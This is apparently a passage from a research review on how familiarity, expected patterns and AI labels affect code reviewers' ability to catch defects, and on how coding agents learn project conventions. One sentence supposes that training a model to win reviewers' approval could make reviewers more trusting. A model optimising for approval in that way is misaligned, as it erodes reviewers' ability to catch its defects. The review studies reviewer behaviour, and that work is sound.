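The exception was the longest program. It starts with two lists of numbers, `x` and `y`, and prints the numbers from each list that fall within certain limits. Then it prints the numbers that `x` and `y` have in common. Slightly shortened, one version ends like this, with the output in the comments:

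```python
x_btwn = between(x, 2, 10)
print x_btwn        # [8, 7, 9]

y_btwn = between(y, -2, 9)
print y_btwn        # [1, 0, 8, 1]

xy_common = common(x, y)
print xy_common     # [8, 9, 0]
```

The last step goes back to the original lists, but 22% of participants answered `[8]`, the value the two filtered lists have in common. One explained afterwards that using the filtered lists had seemed like the next logical step.

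Each year of Python experience raised the odds of this mistake by 44%, although Hansen and colleagues had expected experienced programmers to do better on this program. Their figures imply that about 12% of people with no Python experience would make the mistake, compared with 21% with two years and 36% with four.

This striking result needs replication because it was unexpected and the researchers tested for effects of experience in many places. The paper also gives the p-value as "< 0.5", which would be no evidence at all, but this is presumably a misprint for "< 0.05" because the paper's table marks the effect as significant.

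Programmers rarely filter two lists and then ignore the results, so someone who has read a lot of code has good reason to expect `common(x_btwn, y_btwn)`. In a real project, `common(x, y)` might well be a bug, and a reviewer who misread it as the line she expected would approve it.

Experience had different effects on other programs:

| Program | Unusual feature | Effect of more experience |
|---|---|---|
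| `between` | The last step ignores the earlier results | More mistakes of one kind |
| `overload` | `+` adds numbers, then joins pieces of text | Slower answers |
| `order` | The program defines its functions in a different order from the one it uses them in | Less of a slowdown |
| `scope` | Functions called `add_1` and `twice` change nothing | Fewer mistakes |
| `counting` | Two blank lines in the middle of a loop | No significant effect |

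One version of `overload` adds two pairs of numbers and then joins "5" and "3" into "53". Experienced programmers slowed down more than beginners on this version, but scores were about the same as on the other versions. They may have slowed down because they noticed the switch from adding to joining, which would fit the first prediction.

In `order`, people with no Python experience needed about 21 seconds longer when the functions were out of order. The gap shrank by about 7 seconds with each year of experience. Hansen and colleagues point out that real programs often define functions out of order, so experienced programmers are used to it.

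The `scope` program shows how strong an expectation can be. It starts with the number 4 and calls `add_1` and then `twice` on it, then repeats both calls. If the functions did what their names suggest, the result would be 22. But each function changes only its own local variable and returns nothing, so the program prints 4. More experienced participants were less likely to give the wrong answer, but around half of all participants still did.

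In one version of `counting`, a line that belongs to a loop comes after two blank lines. With the blank lines, 59% of people thought the line was outside the loop, compared with 15% without them. Experienced programmers were no better at avoiding this mistake.

The program closest to a planted defect was `initvar`, which multiplies the numbers from 1 to 4 in one loop and adds them up in another. In some versions the sum starts at 1 instead of 0, so it comes to 11 instead of 10. Hansen and colleagues expected experienced programmers to overlook this and answer as if the sum started at 0, but they found no sign of it. Scores were lowest on the ordinary version, probably because people struggled with the multiplication. In the version where both starting values were unusual, the product was simply 0.

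So few people may have fallen for the altered sum because the task asked them to write down the program's exact output, which they couldn't do without using the starting value. A reviewer can approve a loop without calculating its total, so she may be more likely to miss this kind of error.

### Expected code in place of actual code

Détienne saw this happen when experts debugged a program that someone else had written. They had trouble finding some errors when they strongly expected a particular value and didn't check whether the code contained it. She thinks this is more likely when people read their own programs, because they have strong expectations about what they wrote. If an AI writes code just as a particular reviewer would, that reviewer might have some of the same problem.

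The advanced programmers in Soloway and Ehrlich's experiment also relied on expectation, tending to complete unusual programs with the usual line. But Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, criticises one of the experiment's programs. The program finds the smallest of several numbers but stores it in a variable called `max`, and participants had to fill in "<" or ">". The only clue to the right answer was that `max` started at a large number, which would be a mistake in a program meant to find the largest one.

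Soloway and Ehrlich meant to test a name that didn't reflect the variable's function. Feitelson objects that the name flatly contradicts the rest of the code, and that participants would have to be especially careful to answer correctly. This weakens the test item as evidence about programming plans, since almost anyone might trust such a prominent name. The objection matters less for code review, where a name that contradicts the code may be the only visible sign of a bug.

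Feitelson also warns researchers that altering well-known code, such as a textbook sorting algorithm, can mislead participants who recognise it and expect it to work as usual. In a study by Ajami and colleagues, people made many more errors interpreting a standard loop when it started or ended in an unusual place. Hansen and colleagues looked for this kind of effect in `initvar` and didn't find it, so the evidence on small changes to familiar loops is mixed.

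Misleading code, which would spoil a researcher's experiment, is a normal hazard for a reviewer. A programmer or coding agent that adapts an existing function can easily leave one boundary wrong, and the result will look almost exactly like code the reviewer has approved before.

Ordinary names can mislead people too. Avidan and Feitelson showed people six functions from utility libraries, with either the original variable names or letters like a, b and c. For three of the functions, people took about as long with either version, but only those who saw the original names made mistakes. Nobody had chosen these names to confuse anyone. A reviewer who knows how a project uses its names might have avoided the mistakes, but the participants had no project to learn from.

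### Security flaws in ordinary library calls

Some errors look normal because the flaw is in how a standard function behaves. Programmers call library functions, which are ready-made pieces of code, without reading how they work. Researchers use the term "blindspot" for a security problem that a programmer overlooks when using such a function. A classic example is `strcpy`, which copies text in C and can write past the end of the space set aside for it. *API Blindspots* (Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, 2018) quotes a programmer from an earlier study who said "developers will assume it's OK to use" `strcpy` because it belongs to the standard library.

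The researchers gave 109 developers, 70 of them professionals, six short Java programs each. Four of the programs called a function with a known blindspot, and the other two used harmless functions. They didn't mention security. For each program, developers explained what the code did and answered a multiple-choice question whose correct answer depended on noticing any flaw.

Developers' odds of answering correctly were 0.44 times as high when the program had a blindspot. For example, if 60% of developers solved a program without a blindspot, about 40% would solve one with a blindspot. The difference came from functions that read and write files or other data streams. With functions for encryption or text, developers did about as well on both kinds of program.

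Developers rated the flawed programs about as familiar and clear as the ones without flaws, and were about equally confident in their answers for both. The average differences were at most about a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. A reviewer therefore can't rely on a sense that something is odd to decide where to look.

Experience didn't predict who would solve the flawed programs, although the estimate for years of programming was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. In *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, Brun, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 129 other developers and 22 Python functions, and again found that blindspots made developers less likely to reason correctly about the code.

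In *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots*, Ivory, Towse and colleagues (2026) gave some of the Python programs to 37 freelancers hired through an advert for a "Code Review". The odds of a correct answer were 0.28 times as high for programs with a blindspot as for programs without one. Programming experience, security knowledge and self-reported familiarity with the functions made no significant difference.

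The freelancers in this last study also took the cognitive reflection test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Of the freelancers, 78% answered all three correctly, compared with 17% of the people in the original study of the test. Ivory and colleagues suspect that some freelancers asked an AI model. If they also did so for the programs, the results partly reflect the model's performance.

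Blindspots are a clear case of errors that come with a familiar pattern. A call to a standard function looks the same whether or not it is safe in that place, and using the function often follows the project's conventions. The experiments compared flawed code with harmless code, and they show that people miss flaws in code that looks ordinary. But they did not compare familiar code with unfamiliar code, so they don't show whether people would have found more flaws in code that looked strange.

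### Proofreading familiar text

Psychologists have tested familiarity more directly with prose, because they can have some people read a passage beforehand and show it to others for the first time. In *Proofreading familiar text*, people found spelling errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew.

In *Fluent Rereading*, Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead had people read the same text four or five times and cross out the misspellings, which were different each time. People read faster with each repetition but still found at least as many misspellings. If code review worked the same way, reviewers could save time on familiar code without missing more errors.

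Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, describe the evidence on how familiarity affects proofreading as contradictory. They cite a study in which people caught fewer errors in text they knew. Its researchers suspected that the materials were responsible, because participants had studied whole essays but proofread only separate sentences, while an earlier study that found a benefit had used whole essays for both.

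*Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* (Burgoyne, Saba-Sadiya and colleagues, 2023) found little support for the common belief that people's own mistakes are the hardest to see. In the first of two eye-tracking experiments, people were at no disadvantage when proofreading their own writing. In the second, they studied their own text until they knew it extremely well, and the disadvantage was weak and not statistically significant. These results are a reason to be cautious about Détienne's suggestion that programmers are especially likely to miss errors in their own code.

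Harris and Perfetti tested predictability, which is closer to surprisal. They gave students a biography of Al Gore with 40 misspelled words. Each misspelling replaced one vowel without changing the pronunciation, such as "systim" for "system". The preceding words made the misspelled word easy to guess half of the time, as in "the solar systim", but not the other half, as in "the cosmos systim".

The 71 students in the analysis found about 86% of the misspellings in unpredictable words and 80% of those in predictable ones. The researchers then told a second group of 52 students to find as many errors as possible and not to worry about understanding the text. These students also missed more errors in predictable words, so the instruction didn't remove the effect. In a third group, who read mainly for information, the difference was in the same direction.

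These results may be compatible with those of Levy and colleagues. Someone who has read a passage before needs less effort to understand it, and may have more attention left for the spelling. But within any passage, a reader probably gives the most predictable words the least attention. Both effects could occur in the same pull request. A reviewer who knows the three layers might have more attention for the query, but only glance at its most routine part.

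A misspelling is also easier to find than most bugs. According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, people find errors within a single word more easily than errors of grammar or meaning, which they can detect only by combining several words. In code, automatic tools catch many misspellings, so a reviewer mostly has to look for errors like "<=" in the overdue-invoices query, where every symbol is valid and only the meaning is wrong.

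### Making text harder to read

If easy reading makes people careless, making reading harder might help. Alter and colleagues tested this idea by giving 40 students the cognitive reflection test in either a clear font or one that was hard to read. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. The students who read the test in the harder font did better.

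The result became famous, but when Meyer, Frederick and colleagues combined the original data with 16 attempts to replicate it in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), they found no effect of font on scores. Across more than 7,000 participants, the average score was 1.43 out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). The harder fonts also slowed people down slightly.

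Research on memory has had similar results. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* cites an analysis of 25 articles with 3,135 participants, in which harder-to-read text had no effect on how much people remembered. *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* lists studies that reported benefits on other tasks, including semantic illusions, where readers overlook a wrong word because it fits the topic. Overlooking such a word is quite similar to missing an error in code. But the paper also lists several studies that found no benefit or failed to replicate one.

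The idea is still offered as practical advice. Collins, in *the study that just wont die disfluency edition*, quotes an article that recommends using a harder-to-read font to find and correct errors.

So there is no good reason to make code look strange in the hope that reviewers will read it more carefully. But the font studies don't rule out a benefit from unfamiliar structure, because a difficult font only makes the letters harder to see, while an unfamiliar structure makes the reviewer work out what the code does. To check whether "late bills" are the same as overdue invoices, the maintainer has to read the query, and she might notice a wrong operator. No experiment has measured how often this happens.

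### More discerning or more trusting

If a reviewer finds fewer defects after an AI starts writing in her project's style, she may have become worse at telling defective code from correct code, or she may just be reporting fewer problems of every kind. The detection rate alone can't show which. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* raises the same problem with research on hard-to-read fonts, where studies that recorded only the share of correct answers could have missed a change in how willing people were to give a particular answer.

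Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every piece of code gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion, which is higher on average for defective code, and that she reports any piece whose suspicion passes a certain threshold. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for defective code and for correct code. Her response bias, c, describes where she puts the threshold. The formulas are

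d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Hits are the detection rate, and false alarms are the share of correct pieces she wrongly reports. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell defective code from correct code. A positive c means she tends not to report problems, and a negative c means she reports them readily.

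Take an invented example in which the reviewer reports 60% of defective functions and 20% of correct ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 and c is about 0.29. After the AI switches to a more familiar style, she reports 45% of defective functions and 10% of correct ones:

| | Less familiar style | More familiar style |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60% | 45% |
| False alarms | 20% | 10% |
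| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.29 | 0.70 |

Her sensitivity has hardly changed, but her threshold for flagging a defect is much higher, so she trusts the code more while being hardly better at telling defective code from sound code. If she had still found 60% of the defects while her false alarm rate fell to 10%, d′ would have risen to 1.53, and the familiar style would have made her a better judge of the code.

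A reviewer's share of correct decisions can rise even as she misses more defects. Suppose she reviews 200 functions, 20 of which are defective. With the less familiar style, she finds 12 defects, misses 8, and raises 36 false alarms, so she is right about 156 functions, or 78%. With the more familiar style, she finds 9 defects, misses 11, and raises 18 false alarms, so she is right about 171 functions, or 85.5%.

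She has missed three more defects and avoided 18 false alarms. If her reviewing time stays the same, the change is for the worse whenever a missed defect does more than six times as much harm as a false alarm. That is almost certainly true of a security flaw, but it may not be true of a slightly confusing error message.

The two predictions about familiarity imply opposite changes in d′. It should rise for errors that break the pattern if familiar surroundings make deviations stand out, but fall, at least for small deviations, if reviewers see what they expect to see. If familiar code seems more trustworthy, c should rise for every kind of error. Training a model to win its reviewers' approval could also raise c, because more trusting reviewers approve more code.

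The existing studies rarely report enough to calculate either number. Harris and Perfetti counted false alarms only for the passage as a whole, so their results don't show whether predictable words made readers less discerning or just less suspicious. Di Biase and colleagues counted false alarms in their experiment on splitting changes, but reviewers could comment on anything, so there was no fixed number of correct pieces to divide by to get a rate. Asking reviewers for a verdict on every function, including the correct ones, would solve this.

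## How people review AI-written code

Reviewers of AI-written code often face an unfamiliar structure while also knowing or suspecting that a model wrote the code. Either factor could slow the review or change what the reviewer reports.

### How AI-written code differs from its surroundings

A model with no example to follow writes code that looks quite different from any particular person's. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, gave six models problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. The models solved them from the description alone, and also with a person's accepted solution to analyse and revise. The researchers then compared the wording of each program with the person's, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same):

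| What the model had | Similarity in Python | Similarity in C/C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Problem description only | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| Description and a person's solution | 0.50 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.80 |

Two people solving the same problem would write different programs, so the low figures don't show that models write unlike people in general. The higher figures are partly due to the task, since a model revising a solution will usually keep the solution's algorithm and style. But models differed in how much they changed. Llama 4 Maverick's Python programs scored 0.85 against the human originals, while GPT-4.1's scored 0.50.

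The models also tended to use longer names with underscores between the words, such as `max_length` where a person had written `ml`. In GitHub repositories linked to research papers, the share of Python function names with underscores also rose, from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Some of these trends began before language models were common, and some of the newer code probably came from models. Whatever the cause, reviewers are reading more code in this style, so it may become more familiar to them even if the models don't change.

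In an existing project, the functions that a coding agent fails to reuse may matter more than the names it chooses. Suppose a billing program already has `find_unpaid_due_before`, and an agent adding payment reminders writes a new function that does the same thing. The diff shows the new function, which is correct, but not the old one, so only a reviewer who already knows about the old one will notice the duplicate.

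Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, measured how often agents reuse existing code rather than rewrite it. They made 75 chains of five tasks in open-source Python libraries, with each task building on the ones before it. Four models worked through all the chains in two agent programs. For each task, a reference solution showed which existing functions an agent could call.

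Even the best combination of model and program failed to call 24.3% of the library functions that the reference solutions used. Agents also failed to reuse at least 13.6% of the functions they had written in earlier tasks, although the instructions listed these functions and encouraged reuse. The agents had opened nearly all their earlier code, so they had usually seen the functions they did not reuse.

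On average, agents read 83.6% of the relevant library code during the first task but only 35.4% during the fifth. The share of chains containing a rewritten version of an existing function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% by the end, while the share of tests passed hardly changed.

The figures for unused functions may overstate the problem, because a sensible solution might not call the same functions as the reference solution. The figures for rewritten functions are harder to dismiss, because Ma and colleagues counted a function as rewritten only if the new code called at least 80% of the functions that the original calls, but not the original itself.

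Reviewers may not object when AI-written code duplicates existing functions. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 617 pull requests to the open-source project crewAI. For each pull request, they measured the closest similarity in meaning between a new function and an existing one. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Yet across a wider set of Python projects, reviewers' comments were more often neutral or positive on agents' pull requests than on people's.

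Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. But reviewers may see no point in getting angry with a machine, and the tone of a comment doesn't show whether the reviewer noticed duplicated code.

### Why maintainers reject code that works

In a study from March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

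The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had originally merged. They accepted only 68% of these the second time, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. These adjusted scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automated tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

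The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The last category covers both verbose code and code that breaks the project's standards, which are different problems. An agent can write 40 lines where ten would do and still follow every convention. The single-function version of the overdue-invoices page is short but ignores the project's three layers. Because the category combines these problems, the results don't show how many patches maintainers rejected for being unfamiliar.

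Newer models may do better than the five in the study, which came out between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems, and the agents had no chance to revise their patches after feedback. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so these tasks probably gave agents few opportunities to choose an unfamiliar architecture.

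LeadDev, a trade publication for software engineering leaders, reported on a year-long study of 3.52 million changes at an unnamed technology company. AI-written C++ changes led to 1.92 times as many blocking review discussions and 1.39 times as many comments. LeadDev attributes this to the AI's lack of context about the codebase. Without that context, AI, like human newcomers, could make real mistakes as well as write unfamiliar code.

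### What an AI label does

METR hid the source of each patch, but reviewers at work usually know it or can guess. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this knowledge alone. They used an eye tracker to record where 32 software practitioners looked while reviewing four Python files of about 77 lines each.

People wrote all of the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Some participants saw a given part with the label and others saw it without, so the researchers could separate the label's effect from the code's.

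Participants spent longer looking at code with the label. For one 25-line segment, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. For a six-line segment with nested conditions, it added about 5 seconds, or a third. It made almost no difference for code that was quick to review.

However, the label didn't change how far participants' eyes jumped from one point to the next. Shorter jumps usually mean closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants took more time without being more thorough. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many of them participants found. It is therefore unclear whether the extra time helped participants find more faults.

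Reviewers needed little extra time for a function that converted Celsius to Kelvin and followed the same pattern as the functions before it. Perhaps a familiar pattern reassures reviewers who distrust AI. But the function was also very simple, and the experiment can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of simplicity.

In interviews, 20 participants said they applied the same standards to all the code, while 12 said they looked for different things in the labelled parts. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors and paid more attention to conventions and consistency with the rest of the code. Those who trusted it less focused on the logic. If an agent matched the project's conventions perfectly, the more trusting reviewers might find nothing to object to, even if the logic was wrong.

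The label also affected how people interpreted strange code. One game developer said that if a person had written it, "there's probably a reason behind it," but in an AI-written function it would just look strange. Reviewers may therefore be more suspicious of an unfamiliar structure when they know a model wrote it.

Other experiments with labels have had mixed results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written. In another, with 28 participants, those who knew that a model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures.

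In the largest of these experiments, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Unfamiliar structure might have the same effect if it also makes code harder to think through, though the experiment didn't test this.

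Even a label that only affects review time can spoil a comparison between AI-written and human-written code. Suppose the maintainer takes 10 minutes to review a colleague's three-layer change and 15 minutes to review an AI-written version in a single function:

| Structure | Reviewer thinks a colleague wrote it | Reviewer thinks an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 10 minutes | Unknown |
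| One function | Unknown | 15 minutes |

The extra five minutes could be due to the structure, the label or both. If she would also take 15 minutes to review a three-layer change with an AI label, teaching the agent to use three layers would save her no time. Records from real projects can't easily supply the missing combinations, because structure and author tend to change together.

Hiding the label doesn't completely stop reviewers from suspecting that an AI wrote the code, because they may recognise a model's habits. An agent that adopted the project's style would remove these clues. Reviewers might then speed up either because the code was easier to follow or because they no longer suspected an AI. For a team that already knows an agent writes its code, a better test would label every version as AI-written and vary only the structure.

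Many practitioners say they are stricter with AI-written code. Of the 239 Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if some uncertainty remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. However, reviewers may not behave as they report. Many of Khojah and colleagues' participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not confirm this.

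### Time and effort on real pull requests

The most detailed data on review time comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company that set a goal in June 2025 for its engineers to double their output with AI. The company labelled the pull requests it attributed to AI.

After June 2025, the labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision and received about 9% more comments from people. These figures account for differences in author, month and size. The number of review rounds was about the same, which suggests that the delay didn't come from extra rounds of revision.

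Like the closing times that Zou and colleagues studied, this period includes waiting, so reviewers didn't necessarily do 20% more work. The labelled changes may also have been more complicated in ways that their size doesn't reflect. The company's records don't measure how well the code followed its conventions, so unfamiliar structure is only one possible cause of the delay.

The way the company reviewed code changed much more than the time per pull request. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and automated tools took over much of the work:

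| Share of pull requests that received | Before AI wrote most of the code | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

About a third of the pull requests therefore took no human review effort. The share that undid an earlier change did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that share wouldn't include defects still unnoticed. Reviewers elsewhere also report a heavier load. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a second paper on the survey of 239 practitioners, Rahman and colleagues found that 77.8% had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

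Data from open-source projects seems to contradict the 20% delay. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), maintainers on average merged pull requests from all five agents faster than people's, though pull requests from four of the agents received more comments. The paper suggests that agents may get smaller, better-defined tasks. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes two typical outcomes for agents' pull requests: an instant merge or a series of failed revisions. An average of the two is a poor guide to how long a reviewer will need for either.

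Comments aren't a reliable measure of review effort either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. About 26% of the comments that people wrote on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Telling an agent to fix a failing test may take only a few seconds, while a reviewer can spend half an hour reading a change and approve it without commenting.

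*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments about AI-written code than about human-written code. The same problem affects this result, because some of the extra rounds may come from harder reviews and some from steering the agent.

Reviewers' behaviour also changes as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer inline comments. Over the same period, the agents' pull requests did not get smaller, and approval rates for people's pull requests in those repositories fell.

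The paper's explanation is that reviewers start to approve agents' code by reflex. But they could also have learned an agent's habits, as they would a colleague's, and become quicker at checking its code. Or they may have learned which tasks an agent does well. Only approval by reflex would necessarily mean that they missed more defects, and the study did not measure this.

A randomised trial can avoid some of these problems. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes one in which some reviewers saw AI-written fixes based on their review comments. They spent 5.5% longer looking at each change than reviewers who saw no fixes, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The slowdown disappeared when the review tool collapsed the fixes by default. This trial varied how much code reviewers saw, not how familiar it was, but a company could use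 the same method to compare two styles of AI-written code.

### The lack of a direct test

No published experiment has varied how well AI-written code fits a reviewer's conventions and measured both review time and defects found. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes closest, comparing code people wrote themselves with code they produced using an AI chat assistant.

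The 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method without AI and another with the assistant, and read the description of a third without solving it. The experimenter then planted small bugs in all three solutions, such as a number that was off by one or a plus sign changed to a minus. Participants did not know beforehand that they would have to search the code for bugs.

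On average, the programmers reviewed their own code 20% faster than the assistant's code, and they found 11% more of the bugs in it. This is encouraging for the idea that code is easier to review when its structure is familiar, because a programmer's own code fits her habits best. It also goes against Détienne's suggestion that programmers are especially likely to miss errors in their own programs.

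But participants knew more than the style of their code, because they had worked out the solution and could remember their decisions. A reviewer would have no such memories of an AI's code, even if it looked exactly like her own. The bugs also came from someone else, so they differed from what participants remembered writing. The experiment did not test whether a participant would find an error caused by her own misunderstanding of the task, which would have matched her expectations.

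A direct test would also need to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers find a share p₁ of the defects in unfamiliar code and p₂ in familiar code. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

chances to find a defect in each version. If the true rates are 60% and 50%, n is about 385, or 77 reviews of each version with five planted defects per review. The experiment on splitting changes by di Biase and colleagues had 42 chances for each version. The formula treats every chance as independent. Defects in the same review usually aren't, which raises the number needed, while having each person review both styles, using different changes, could lower it.

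## How coding agents pick up conventions from existing code and written rules

A coding agent can follow a project's conventions without any change to its model's weights, but it needs a way to find out what those conventions are. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add the overdue-invoices page. The agent has the developer's task description and its own defaults, which are the habits its model acquired in training. It can also open files such as `invoice_routes.py` and use the code there as repository precedent, meaning an example to follow. Many projects add an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent software loads at the start of every session.

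Instruction files and code reach the model differently. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts the instruction file in the model's input under a heading with an instruction to follow it exactly. Code arrives only as tool output when the agent opens a file, so the model receives the whole instruction file but only part of the code.

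Ma and colleagues found that agents don't always reuse the code they have seen, and that giving them the full source of their earlier functions barely helped.

### Precedent against defaults

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested what agents do when existing code and written rules disagree. They ran 5,625 trials with four agents, two using Claude models and two using GPT models. Most trials used a small Python program for managing tasks and projects. It had six endpoints (addresses to which other programs send requests), three for tasks and three for projects, each in its own file. The agent had to add an endpoint that looks up a single task.

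The new endpoint could return the task's ID as a number or as a string (a piece of text):

```python
{"id": task.id}        # returns 17
{"id": str(task.id)}   # returns "17"
```

The tests accepted both. In a real project, though, a program that expects numbers might fail when it gets a string, so a reviewer would want the new endpoint to match the others. The researchers studied six such pairs:

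| Choice | Agents' default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Task ID | Number | String |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Response | The task's details alone | The details inside a `data` field |
| Yes/no fields | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Errors | Return an error directly | Raise an exception |
| Priority labels | Look them up in a table | Use a chain of `if` statements |

In the first stage, the researchers removed all six endpoints so that the agents had no example to follow. The four agents had the same defaults and chose them in 359 of 360 trials.

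In the second stage, the researchers put the endpoints back and controlled which version each one used. When all six used the opposite of the default, the agents followed them, again in 359 of 360 trials. But the task description in this stage told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, without saying what they were. The result therefore shows that agents can recognise and copy a convention when asked, but not how often they would do so otherwise.

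The request doesn't explain which files the agents copied from, because it didn't mention any. This is how often they used the alternative when only some of the files did:

| Files that used the alternative | Trials in which the agent used it |
|---|---|
| One of the three task files | 21% |
| Two of the three task files | 49% |
| All three task files, no project files | 96% |
| All three project files, no task files | 4% |

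In 45 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had project files with string IDs in its context. In 22 of those trials, it discussed the conflict between these files and the task files, then followed the task files anyway.

Reviewers would often welcome this preference, since they are likely to compare a new invoice function with the existing ones. But it may also keep better conventions from spreading. If the billing team's code for supplier bills starts reporting errors in a clearer way, an agent working on invoices will probably keep using the old way.

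The number of examples sometimes mattered less than which file they were in. For field names, a single example in the file that lists tasks led Sonnet to use the alternative in 11 of 15 trials. Two examples, in the files that create and update tasks, had no effect in any of 15 trials. Perhaps listing tasks seemed more like looking one up than creating or updating one did, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

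### Changing course with a written rule

A team may want new code to differ from its old code. In the third stage, Zhu and colleagues made all six endpoints use one version and asked for the other in different ways. They used two of the pairs, task IDs and response format, and two of the agents:

| Guidance | Trials with working code in the requested version |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
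| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The written rule for task IDs required strings in the new endpoint and specified that this took precedence over the existing code. The code example only showed `"id": str(task.id)`. GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time, while Sonnet did not follow it in any of its 15 trials with task IDs. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because only the rule covered what to do about the conflict. An example with a note that it overrides the existing code might have worked just as well.

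In separate trials, the rule worked in 60 of 60 cases whether it was in the task description or the instruction file. Zhu and colleagues also tested four open-source projects in Python, Go and TypeScript. The agents handled errors the same way as the neighbouring code in all 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify. They matched its response format in 355 of 417. When the researchers asked for a different response format in the instruction file, success rose from 0 to 117 of 120 trials.

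These are all small choices within a function or a response. An agent that copies the right ID format could still put the overdue-invoices query in the routes file, and this experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

### Collecting a project's rules

Neighbouring code also can't show an agent everything a project requires. Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates, requires a changelog entry for every code change. An agent using the model Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to one of Jinja's functions, along with tests and documentation. The patch passed all 171 functional checks but had no changelog entry. A maintainer would have had to notice this and ask for one.

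He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, give this example to explain why they built RepoNorm. The system collects a project's norms before an agent starts work. It records each norm as a rule, the files it applies to, the conditions for applying it, and any exceptions. It works in four steps:

1. **Extract stated norms.** A model reads contribution guides, configuration files and other documents. From "For new tests, use pytest", it records the rule "use pytest", the folder `tests/`, and the condition that someone is adding a test.
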